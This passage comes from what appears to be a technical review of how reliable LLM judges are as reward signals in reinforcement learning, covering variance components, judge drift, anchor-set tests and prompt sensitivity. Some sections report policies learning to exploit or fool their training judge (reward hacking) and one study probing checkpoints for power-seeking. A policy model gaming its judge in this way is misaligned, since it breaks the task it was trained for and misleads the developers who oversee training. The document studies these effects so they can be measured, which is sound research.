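$$\frac{0.30}{100} + \frac{0.01}{1} + \frac{0.20}{100} + \frac{0.30}{100} = 0.018$$

and the coefficient is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.018) = 0.69. More than half of the error comes from checkpoint × judge, which started out as by far the smallest source of error, because the other components shrink with the number of prompts and this one doesn't.

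The last column of the next table gives the smallest difference between two checkpoints that would be statistically significant at the 5% level, $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$.

| Judges | Prompts | Runs | Scores per checkpoint | Coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
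| 1 | no limit | 1 | no limit | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 300 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

With one judge, the coefficient can't exceed 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80, however many prompts the developer adds. Two judges on 100 prompts do as well as one judge on 1,000, with a fifth as many scores. Adding repeat runs helps least. Even the best design in the table can't distinguish two checkpoints that are 0.20 apart, which is one standard deviation of true checkpoint scores.

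Using only one wording of the instructions lowers the ceiling further, because with one judge and one wording, the components for checkpoint × wording and checkpoint × judge × wording also stay at full size.

### 350,000 judgments

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this ceiling for real judges, using about 350,000 judgments. The objects were 42 systems, made by running 14 models in three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored every answer from 0 to 5, three times. The prompts came from three popular benchmarks and from a set that Anand had screened for prompts on which systems differ. (At first, the service that ran the judges returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeat runs, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.)

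For a single judge and unlimited prompts, the coefficient tends to

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

where $s$ stands for system. Anand fitted the model once with all nine judges and once with the six that were current models. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second copy of one of the six from a different provider. The last two columns show how many judges it would take to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts and three runs.

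| Prompts from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges for 0.8, nine-judge fit | Judges for 0.8, six-judge fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The algebra implies that there is a ceiling, but its height depends heavily on which judges are included. None of the four sets of prompts reaches 0.8 with all nine judges, while three do with only the six current ones. The estimates are also fairly uncertain. For MT-Bench, the 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.71 with nine judges and 0.68 to 0.87 with six, and the Arena-Hard figures are based on only 17 prompts.

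A smaller study shows the same sensitivity. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer MT-Bench questions and score one another's answers. Applying the hand calculation above to its 25 published averages gives components of about 0.44 for system and 0.33 for system × judge, so the ceiling is 0.57. Without the smallest judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, the ceiling rises to 0.77. Qwen's averages for the five models all lay between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, while Claude's ranged from 5.99 to 8.68. Much of the interaction therefore came from a judge that barely separated the models.

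Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the interaction component about as much as theory predicts. If $k$ judges have independent errors, their average should have an interaction component of $\sigma^2_{sj}/k$. Anand put the judges in random groups of two and three and found components between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted size. Running the same model through two providers brought almost none of this benefit, because the two copies disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different models did.

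Not every judge on a panel has to score every answer. Zhu and colleagues rotated their five judges across the answers, so each answer needed only one call but every judge's general leniency carried equal weight. With five calls per question, the winner differed from the full panel's choice 20% of the time, compared with 51% when one randomly chosen judge did all the scoring.

It isn't clear how well Anand's ceilings apply to checkpoints. The 42 systems spanned about two years of progress, and checkpoints from a single run are probably much more alike. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of score variance due to systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench and from 16.6% to 1.9% on the screened set. A single judge put neighbouring systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance. But checkpoints of one policy tend to write in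 a similar style, so judges might disagree less about them, which would raise the ceiling.

### Pairwise comparisons

Anand also tried a pairwise format, in which four judges compared each system's answer with one from GPT-4o-mini. The test used 12 systems, 24 prompts, two runs and both orders of presentation. For the 11 systems with complete data, the ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. It was still between 0.954 and 0.974 when Anand dropped the models from 2023.

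Anand concludes that low ceilings are a property of scoring single answers against a rubric, and that one pairwise judge is enough. I think the evidence for a large pairwise advantage is weaker than this conclusion implies. The pairwise intervals lie above all the ceilings in the nine-judge fit. But with six current judges, single-answer scoring already reached 0.93 on the screened set, and without the 2023 models, one pairwise interval extends down to 0.824. The pairwise test also used a different and smaller panel. Pairwise judging probably has a higher ceiling, but a fair estimate of the difference would require the same judges, systems and prompts in both formats.

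An evaluation with a high ceiling can still miss small differences in win rate. With 30 prompts and one judge, the smallest detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points, and with 500 prompts it was still about 10 points.

### What the components mean for training

$\sigma^2_c$ measures the change over training that the judges agree on. A large $\sigma^2_{ci}$ means the policy has improved more on some prompts than on others. The residual and the judges' general leniency matter less because they mostly cancel out in GRPO.

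When the policy learns to exploit one judge, the effect appears in the checkpoint × judge interaction. In the hand example, judge A's score rises by 0.40 over the run, but the scores from B and C rise by only 0.10. If the exploit works only on certain prompts, such as those the policy can't solve, the effect also appears in the three-way interaction between checkpoint, judge and prompt.

A large checkpoint × judge component isn't proof of exploitation, though. Judge A might have detected a real improvement that B and C missed, or it might just use more of the scale, as Claude did compared with Qwen. Gold labels on some of the disputed answers would help distinguish these explanations.

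The formulas above treat judges as random draws from a population of acceptable judges, but the training judge is not a random draw, because the policy has spent the whole run learning to score well with it. Its interaction with later checkpoints will tend to be positive and can grow as training continues. Adding it to the panel makes the results harder to interpret. In the hand example, the mean improvement across all three judges is 0.20, twice the mean for B and C. It seems better to estimate the variance components from judges that played no part in training and report how far the training judge departs from them. Here that gap is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

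Generalizability theory also allows for fixed facets, where the results apply only to the judges actually used. If the judge is fixed, the checkpoint × judge component counts as part of the true score. In the worked D-study, one judge and 1,000 prompts then give a coefficient of (0.04 + 0.01)/(0.05 + 0.0008) = 0.98 instead of 0.79. The 0.98 means that the developer has measured very precisely how the training judge scores each checkpoint. The 0.79 measures how well those scores stand in for the average over all acceptable judges.

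Repeatability checks have the same limitation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' emails. For each combination of model and wording, agreement across repeat runs was between 0.91 and 0.94. But the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74 when other models and wordings also counted as acceptable. Five repeat runs raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

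A D-study also assumes that the components stay the same, and training may change them. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, applied 24 automated scoring set-ups to exam essays and found that reliability was 0.88 for the essays with the most predictable words and 0.84 for those with the least predictable. The difference is small, but a thousand steps of reinforcement learning could change a policy's answers by much more than the essays differed from one another. Components estimated from the starting policy's answers are therefore only a first guess for later checkpoints.

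### Errors that all judges share

Suppose that judges B and C had the same blind spot as judge A, and their scores also rose by 0.40. The interaction would be zero and the ceiling would be 1.00, even if the policy had learned nothing except how to please judges. In the notation of the previous section, let $\bar b$ be the bias averaged over all acceptable judges. Then

$$\sigma^2_c = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar b) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\bar b)$$

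where the variances are taken over checkpoints. The method can't separate these three terms, because scores alone contain no information about which part is quality. A shared bias that grows during training can therefore make the judges look more reliable.

Kishore built such an error into the simulated ratings by making every model reward longer answers. The averaged ratings still had a coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings. The bias became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with answer length.

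Real judges share errors too. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with each other more than with expert observers. Hardy and Kim also combined the models, either by requiring a unanimous vote or by giving more weight to those with better benchmark scores. Both methods made the ratings match students' learning gains even less well. Some of the disagreement with the experts may have arisen because the experts watched the lessons on video instead of reading transcripts.

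Hardy and Kim also brought shared errors into the analysis by applying generalizability theory to the squared difference between each rating and the learning gains, rather than to the ratings themselves. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variance in this error, so switching to another model would have reduced it only slightly. Learning gains are a noisy measure of teaching, but the same method would work in a training study with gold labels for some of the answers.

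Reinforcement learning can also produce errors that judges share. Liu and colleagues' policies fooled the gold judge with answers that also scored well on Arena-Hard and with GPT-4.1. A panel of such judges would have mistaken at least part of that gain for better quality.

Adding judges can also improve reliability more than accuracy. On a set of news summaries, Anand went from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles. The reliability coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, while the rank correlation with three human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

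### What training studies have measured

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run the full design on the checkpoints of a training run, though a few come close.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) comes closest to estimating a checkpoint × judge component, which measures how much the change in scores between checkpoints depends on the judge. They trained policies on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, the training judge and a panel of three frontier models scored the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts. With GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the training judge's scores stayed close to the panel's. But Mahmoud and colleagues combined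 the three frontier models' judgments into one verdict and did not report variance components.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used two judges, GPT-4o as the main judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the second, to look for signs of power-seeking in 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 on 76 fixed prompts. The judges did not supply the reward. They agreed on 55% of answers at step 200 and 88% at the final checkpoint, while GPT-4o flagged 46% and 12% of answers at those checkpoints. Both agreement figures are therefore within two points of the share of answers that GPT-4o did not flag, and so is the average over all 16 checkpoints. The same pattern would appear if Gemini flagged almost nothing throughout. In that case, the higher agreement at the end would not mean that the later answers were easier to judge, and the rise and fall that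 GPT-4o reported would be mostly a checkpoint × judge effect.

Sometimes the interaction is small. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) used five scorers, two of them language models, to grade the same saved answers from seven trained mathematics policies. The policies had improved by 28 to 33 percentage points, and the scorers' estimates for any one policy differed by at most 1.1 points. This was an easy case, because the scorers had reference answers and a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts passed. On programming tasks, both language models scored the untrained policy above 95%, and their rankings of the trained policies differed. All the trained policies came from step 4,000 of separate runs, so these results don't show how the interaction develops during training.

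Wang crossed two policies with a range of judges, but scored each trained policy's answers only with the judge that trained it and an answer key. None of these studies varied the wording of the judges' instructions as a facet. Mahmoud and colleagues could probably run a partial G-study on their existing data by analysing the three frontier models separately.

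## Has the judge changed, or has the policy?

The variance components in the last section are based on the assumption that each judge keeps the same standard throughout a run. If a judge becomes stricter halfway through, the reward falls even though the policy's answers are as good as before, and a developer who sees only the reward curve may think the policy has got worse. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the judge's standard has changed when only the policy's answers have.

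### Rater drift in human scoring

Exam boards have long had to deal with rater drift, a change over time in how a rater scores the same material. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) lists drift in severity among the things scoring programmes need to monitor. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, name learning, fatigue and adaptation as possible causes. A rater may also compare each piece of work with the one before it.

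A frozen language model that grades each answer in a separate call has no memory of earlier answers, so they can't shift its standard. An AI judge's standard usually changes because somebody changed the judge. The provider may have replaced the model, or the developer may have edited the instructions or trained the judge further.

The standard tool for measuring severity is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it to compare AI raters of hateful comments. For a policy's answers, the same model is

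$$\ln\frac{\Pr(X_{nij}=k)}{\Pr(X_{nij}=k-1)} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k)$$

where $X_{nij}$ is the score that judge $j$ gives answer $n$ on criterion $i$. The terms on the right are:

- $\theta_n$, the quality of the answer
- $\delta_i$, how hard it is to score well on the criterion
- $\alpha_j$, the severity of the judge
- $\tau_k$, how hard it is to get from a score of $k-1$ to a score of $k$

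All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. If the right-hand side is 0, a judge choosing between a 3 and a 4 picks the 4 half the time. A judge one logit more severe picks it 27% of the time.

To allow for drift, we can subtract a rater-by-time term $\beta_{jt}$, which is how much more severe judge $j$ is in period $t$ than on average. But we can't estimate this term from an ordinary training run. Suppose one judge scores all the answers, and each period has new ones. If we add 0.5 to the quality of every answer in period $t$ and also add 0.5 to $\beta_{jt}$, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. So we can't tell from the scores whether the policy got better and the judge got stricter, or neither changed. To separate the two, we need the judge to score some of the same answers in both periods, or we need another way to determine the quality of the new answers. Scores from other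 judges help only if those judges haven't drifted in the same direction.

A rater-by-group term works the same way, except that it measures a rater's extra severity towards one kind of work. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models rate social media comments aimed at 14 different groups of people, and estimated a term for each combination of model and group. Of the 126 terms, 82 differed significantly from zero. For example, all nine models were more likely to flag comments aimed at Muslims as hateful than their general severity predicted.

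They also estimated each model's severity twice on the same comments, once with the survey questions in normal order and once in reverse. Reversing the order significantly changed the severity of four models. A developer could use this design to compare a judge before and after an update.

The group term matters for training because a stable bias towards one kind of answer can look like drift. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the false-positive rate rose from 0.11 to 0.67 although the judge never changed. A model with a time term but no group term would estimate that the judge had become 2.8 logits more lenient towards wrong answers. Adding a separate term for persuasive answers removes the apparent drift and gives a constant difference of 4.4 logits between ordinary and persuasive wrong answers. This only works if the analyst already knows which kinds of answer to separate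 and has gold labels for them.

Severity terms also leave out errors on particular answers. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the Rasch model separately to human ratings and to ratings by 17 language models of the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. The researchers also measured how far the ratings of each summary on each dimension strayed from the fitted model's predictions, as a sign of which cases were hard to judge. On this measure, the correlation between humans and models was only 0.15. Expert raters and the larger models agreed much better on quality (a rank correlation of 0.69), but their agreement on the hard cases was still only 0.09. So correcting a judge for its severity may do little about the particular answers it gets wrong.

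### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most thorough measurements of severity in AI judges come from grading student essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is a pre-registered audit of 12 models from four providers. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam (on a scale from 0 to 1,000) and 1,400 English essays from a public scoring competition. Each model scored each essay at least three times. One model is missing from the English results because its provider withdrew access partway through the study.

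On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient, at 30 points above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, at 189 points below it. These two judges' correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't depend on a judge's average score, so it can't reveal differences in severity.

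Trained human raters differ much less in severity than the AI judges do. The two human raters of each English essay set were about 1% of the scale apart on average, while the AI judges spanned 15% to 33% of it. The range of 11 judges will usually be wider than the gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' severities was still 8 to 15 times the value implied by the human pairs.

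Five pairs of judges were older and newer models from the same provider, which made it possible to measure what an upgrade does to the scores:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They don't follow a pattern, and the two Sonnet upgrades went in opposite directions. Agreement with the human scores also clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed. Since all the models ran on one hosted platform, some of the shifts may come from the serving software rather than the weights.

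A shift of 133 points is 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so a school that changed judges between two years could see a large drop in scores even if students' performance hadn't declined. In GRPO, the same shift would do less damage, because a uniform change in severity cancels out within a group. The reward curve would still drop, and any fixed pass mark would represent a different standard. The shift would also distort the update if a provider switched judge versions partway through grading a group.

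A small set of fixed essays is enough to detect most of these changes. In a follow-up that was not pre-registered, Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that has both versions of the judge score the same 20 essays and tests whether the average difference is zero. It had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four shifts, but 20 essays were too few for the 19-point change in Opus, which took about 100. As a rough guide, if the differences between versions have a standard deviation of $s$ from essay to essay, a test on $m$ essays has 80% power to detect a shift of about $2.8\,s/\sqrt{m}$. The smallest $s$ in the audit was 47 points. At that value, 20 essays can reliably detect a shift of about 30 points, and 100 can detect one of about 13.

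Repeat runs made the scores more stable but not more accurate. Nine of the judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Sunkavalli had also predicted that the best judge would match a second human rater in accuracy. After averaging three runs, this was true for only one of the four English essay sets.

Correcting each judge's average offset helped more, but left most of the error. The judges' typical error on the Portuguese essays was 191 points. Subtracting the offset lowered this to 167 when it was estimated from ten human-scored essays, and to 160 when it was estimated from 100. For the original Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges, the correction cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark of 600 from 56% to 10%, but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

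### A test with fixed anchors

Sunkavalli's monitor compares two known versions of a judge, but a developer may not know when the judge changed, or whether it did. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for this situation, meant for companies that use an AI judge to monitor a product. If the score falls, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter.

The method starts with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with human labels. Before monitoring begins, the judge scores every anchor, and the average gap between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline. Later, after every fifth new item, for example, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. With the judge's score $y$ and the human label $h$ both between 0 and 1, the gap is rescaled as

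$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

so that it also lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means exact agreement.

A betting test then looks for a change in the average gap. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become harsher. If the baseline is $g_0$, each new gap multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g)$$

where the stake $\lambda$ can depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money in the long run. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. The developer can therefore look at the result after every single re-score without raising the false-alarm rate above $\alpha$. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, and each criterion has its own pair of gamblers. With five criteria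 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the alarm goes off when any of the ten reaches a wealth of 100.

If the baseline is 0.5 and the judge starts scoring everything 0.25 lower, the rescaled gap falls by 0.125. At the largest stake allowed, $\lambda = 2$, each re-score multiplies the wealth by 1.25, so the wealth passes 100 on the 21st re-score, after about 105 new items. In Li's simulations with a shift of this size and added noise, the median on one dataset was 120 items.

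A separate test watches the judge's scores on new items for a fall in quality. Li combines the two alarms as follows:

- If neither goes off, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is that the judge has changed.
- If the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm stays silent for that whole waiting period, the verdict is that the product has changed.

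When both have changed, the rule normally attributes the change to the judge. This is deliberate, because a changed judge's scores are not good evidence about the product.

Li tested the method on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (assistant answers) and TL;DR (summaries). In each simulated stream of 1,200 items, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge after item 300. With 200 anchors and a re-score after every fifth item, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 streams of assistant answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and a re-score after every 20th item, it detected the change in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. All the streams are repeated simulations of one real version change, so they don't show how well the method would detect others.

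The new judge was slightly more lenient, which made attribution easy because the product alarm responds only to falling scores. Li therefore also tested a stricter prompt, in some streams together with a real decline in the product. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. With a waiting period of 50 items, it was right in 91 and 115 streams, respectively. The method also needs the anchors to detect the change quickly enough. In a simulated shift with the smaller anchor set, the product alarm usually went off too early, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams of assistant answers.

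Li compared the betting test with a rolling z-test, which checks the most recent gaps against the baseline at the 5% level after each re-score. The z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67% of the unchanged streams of summaries, because each check has a small chance of a false alarm and a stream of 1,200 items contains up to 240 checks. The betting test had a false-alarm rate of 3% and took a median of 498 items to detect the new Gemini judge on HelpSteer2. A single reinforcement learning step with 64 prompts and eight answers to each would produce 512 items.

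### Changes that an average can miss

Li's test and Sunkavalli's monitor both look for a shift in average scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that a new version of a judge can also rank the answers differently or stop distinguishing between them. They compared older and newer versions of three open-weight models as judges of machine learning research proposals. In this table, a positive shift means that the new version is stricter, and the last two columns describe its ranking.

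| Change of judge | Average shift (standard deviations) | Change in the top 30% | Tied pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 59% | 86% |

Some of the change in the top 30% is noise, because running the same version twice also changes the ranking. Beyond that noise, the new versions added 12 percentage points of change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

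The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each. A judge like this would give GRPO little training signal. If each of eight answers independently had a 93% chance of getting that score, all eight would tie in 56% of groups. The collapse did not occur when the same model judged code reviews, so anchors need to come from the task that the judge will grade.

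The new Gemma judge was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, changes that mostly cancelled in the average. The average shift was +0.30 on the anchors, which included proposals built to be clearly good or clearly flawed, compared with +0.11 on the larger set. A change that differs between weak and strong proposals can matter more for GRPO than a uniform shift, because it alters the score differences between answers in a group.

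Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new version of the judge with about 200 calls before using it. They first check for scores bunched on one value, then for changes in the ranking, and then for a shift in the average. They would reject a judge that fails the first test. If the ranking has changed, they recommend re-scoring everything or keeping the old judge, and if only the average has moved, calibrating the new scores. They set the thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the thresholds need testing on other judges and tasks.

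### What fixed anchors can't detect

Li proves that the anchor scores depend only on the anchors, their labels and the current judge. This lets the method distinguish a changed judge from a changed product, but it also limits the method's use in training. With a frozen judge, all three stay the same, so the judge keeps passing the anchor test (apart from rare false alarms) no matter what the policy learns to write.

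In the three-kinds example, the judge's accuracy on a large anchor set from the starting policy would be 91% both before and after training, even though its accuracy on the policy's current answers fell to 52%. Li's product alarm wouldn't go off, because it detects falling scores and the reward was rising. A developer relying on both checks would conclude that nothing had changed. If the developer stores the judge's weights and instructions locally, comparing the files would give nearly the same assurance as the anchors with almost no effort.

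To check whether a frozen judge is still accurate, developers need gold labels for fresh answers from the current checkpoint. The number of labels needed depends on how common the judge's errors are. If its error rate on fresh answers rises while its anchor scores stay the same, the likely cause is a change in the policy's answers.

When both the judge and the policy have changed, the developer can separate the effects by having each version of the judge score both old and new answers. Suppose this gives the following false-positive rates:

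| | Answers from step 0 | Answers from step 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old judge | 11% | 30% |
| New judge | 14% | 40% |

The false-positive rate rose by 29 points over the run. The change in the policy's answers accounts for 19 of those points, since even the old judge would have accepted 30% of the new wrong answers. The change in the judge accounts for the other 10. An anchor set of answers from step 0 would have shown an increase of only 3 points, because the new judge is worse mainly on answers that the policy wasn't writing then. Separating the two effects requires access to the old judge, which a hosted service can withdraw, as happened in Sunkavalli's study.

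### When the judge or its rubric is updated

Anchors are more useful when developers expect the judge to change during training. If they edit its prompt or switch to a new version, re-scoring the anchors shows how the change affected the scores for a fixed set of answers. A judge that trains along with the policy, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, can change its grading at every step. For such a judge, it would be more useful to track how large the change is, and whether the judge is moving towards the gold labels or away from them, than to set an alarm for any change. That alarm would soon go off and give the developer little information.

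Adding a criterion to a rubric may change an answer's correct score even if the answer and the judge stay the same. Human labels of overall quality can still serve as anchors, but old labels for individual criteria may no longer apply. When a model writes a new rubric for each prompt, developers can test the judge by re-scoring old answers with their original rubrics, and test the rubric writer by having it write new rubrics for the same answers.

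These distinctions help with one report of a reward that appeared to drift. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, trained an image model for virtual try-on, which takes a photo of a person and a photo of a garment and produces an image of the person wearing it. In one of their runs, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each pair of photos and then checked the policy's images against it. The share of criteria that it marked as failed went down and then up again:

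| Training steps | Criteria failed |
| --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 11% |
| 6–19 | 14% |
| Around 40 | 3% |
| Around 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality at different times, and they call the reward "non-stationary". The judge itself may have changed, since they used GPT-5-mini through an API and warn that API changes could silently alter the rewards. But they don't report scoring the same images again later, which would have tested this directly.

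Their other results suggest that image quality fell. A separate metric, in which GPT-5 counts errors and gives serious ones more weight, rose from 5.06 at step 40 to about 5.6 at step 60. They also describe images from this run as blurred, with washed-out textures. So at least part of the rise in failed criteria after step 40 probably reflects worse images.

However, worse images may not fully explain why the judge failed more criteria at step 60 than at the start, because the error count at step 60 was still below the untrained model's 6.0. The judge may have become stricter, or the rubrics may have been harder, since each pair of photos had its own. Each figure also seems to be based on few pairs. A parallel run logged 24 images per step, or three pairs at eight images per pair. If the rubric run was the same size, the 11% for steps 1–5 comes from about 15 pairs. The error count is also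 an imperfect measure of quality, since its only check against human preferences used 25 sets of images.

If the images and rubrics from around step 40 still exist, the developers could largely settle whether the judge has changed by having the current GPT-5-mini check the old images against their original rubrics. This would take a few hundred calls. A failure rate near 3% would mean that the judge had not changed noticeably, and the later rise must have come from the images or the new rubrics. A rate near 15% would mean that the judge had become stricter.

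## How much do verdicts depend on the wording and layout of the judge's instructions?

Rewriting the instructions can change a judge's scores even when the judge model and the answers stay the same. The term "prompt sensitivity" often combines the effect of wording with the effects of the order of the material, the scoring scale and template, and random sampling.

### Rewording the instructions

Any measurement of wording effects depends on what counts as the same instructions. Kishore allows changes to the judge's assigned role, the output format and the order of the scale's descriptions, but treats an added criterion as a new instrument. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests only typos, line breaks and synonyms, and treats full rewording as a new instrument that needs its own validation. Because the two papers test different changes, a judge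 could easily pass one test and fail the other.

The benchmark *JudgeSense* (2026) uses pairs of instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. It scores a judge by the share of pairs on which both verdicts match, so a score below 0.8 means the verdicts differ on more than one pair in five. Some of those differences would have occurred without the rewording, because judges don't always repeat their verdicts even when the instructions are identical. For example, if a judge repeated its verdict 88% of the time with identical instructions and 80% of the time with reworded ones, the rewording would add only 8 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement.

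In the essay-scoring audit, Sunkavalli had 11 judges re-score 250 Portuguese and 350 English essays with a paraphrased rubric, then checked whether the judges' order from most lenient to most severe changed. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original and paraphrased rubrics was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English, which means that about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places in Portuguese and 12 in English. Each language had only one paraphrase and the essays came from different sources, so the results don't show that English rubrics are more fragile. On one of the English essay sets, seven of the judges also differed in severity by no more than about 3% of the scale, so small shifts could reorder them.

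Developers often reword a judge's instructions to make it agree better with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. One of these systems tuned a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. The judge matched the reference score on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54 directories. If the 54 include the original 15 and the judge scored those the same way, it matched on about 41% of the other 39. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because engineers scored the first 15 and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

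Wahi also reports results for six versions of this judge's prompt. The second to fifth versions added stricter definitions, score caps and checking steps, and none beat the original. The sixth made the judge write its rationale before its score, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that changing the structure works better than changing the rubric's text, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the 54 directories, the judge matched on 25 with the original prompt, 23 to 25 with the next four and 28 with the last, so the sixth version beat the original by only three directories.

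### The order of answers and criteria

In Anand's pairwise test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25 points.

If coming first helped every answer equally, the effect would mostly cancel out in GRPO as long as the policy's answers always came first. The variation between systems suggests that the effect depends partly on the answer, so a policy could learn to write answers that benefit more from coming first. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this problem.

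Verdicts can also depend on whether a rubric judge checks all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two, Qwen2.5-3B marked more criteria as met with a single call, especially those in the first and middle parts of the rubric. The effect was much smaller for gpt-oss-20b.

### Scale, template and sampling randomness

Anand's main study used a generic rubric with scores from 0 to 5. MT-Bench has its own template, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Anand tried both on the same 33 prompts, with the same 38 systems and eight judges:

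| | Generic rubric | MT-Bench's own set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of score variance due to the system | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Ceiling for a single judge | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 (30 prompts, three runs) | 18 | 3 |

This is a large improvement without extra calls, but all three features changed at once. Much of it may come from the reference answers, which give the judge information that a change of layout could not.

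Sampling randomness is easier to reduce. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7 in the main audit and also at 0, which removes most of the randomness in choosing each word. The higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeat runs, depending on the judge. It hardly affected severity, since the judges' average scores differed by at most 9 points out of 1,000 between the two settings.

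Kishore points out that a low temperature doesn't reduce the effect of wording. In Kishore's simulation, running four wordings once each gave a reliability of 0.84, higher than running one wording five times. That result follows from the variances Kishore chose, so varying the wording could help a real judge more or less than this.

### Which format trains the best policy?

Zhang and colleagues compared judging formats by the policies they produced. They trained two small policies with two judges and tested them on four sets of questions, which gives 16 comparisons for each choice of format. They also measured how well each judge separated the answers in a group, using two statistics:

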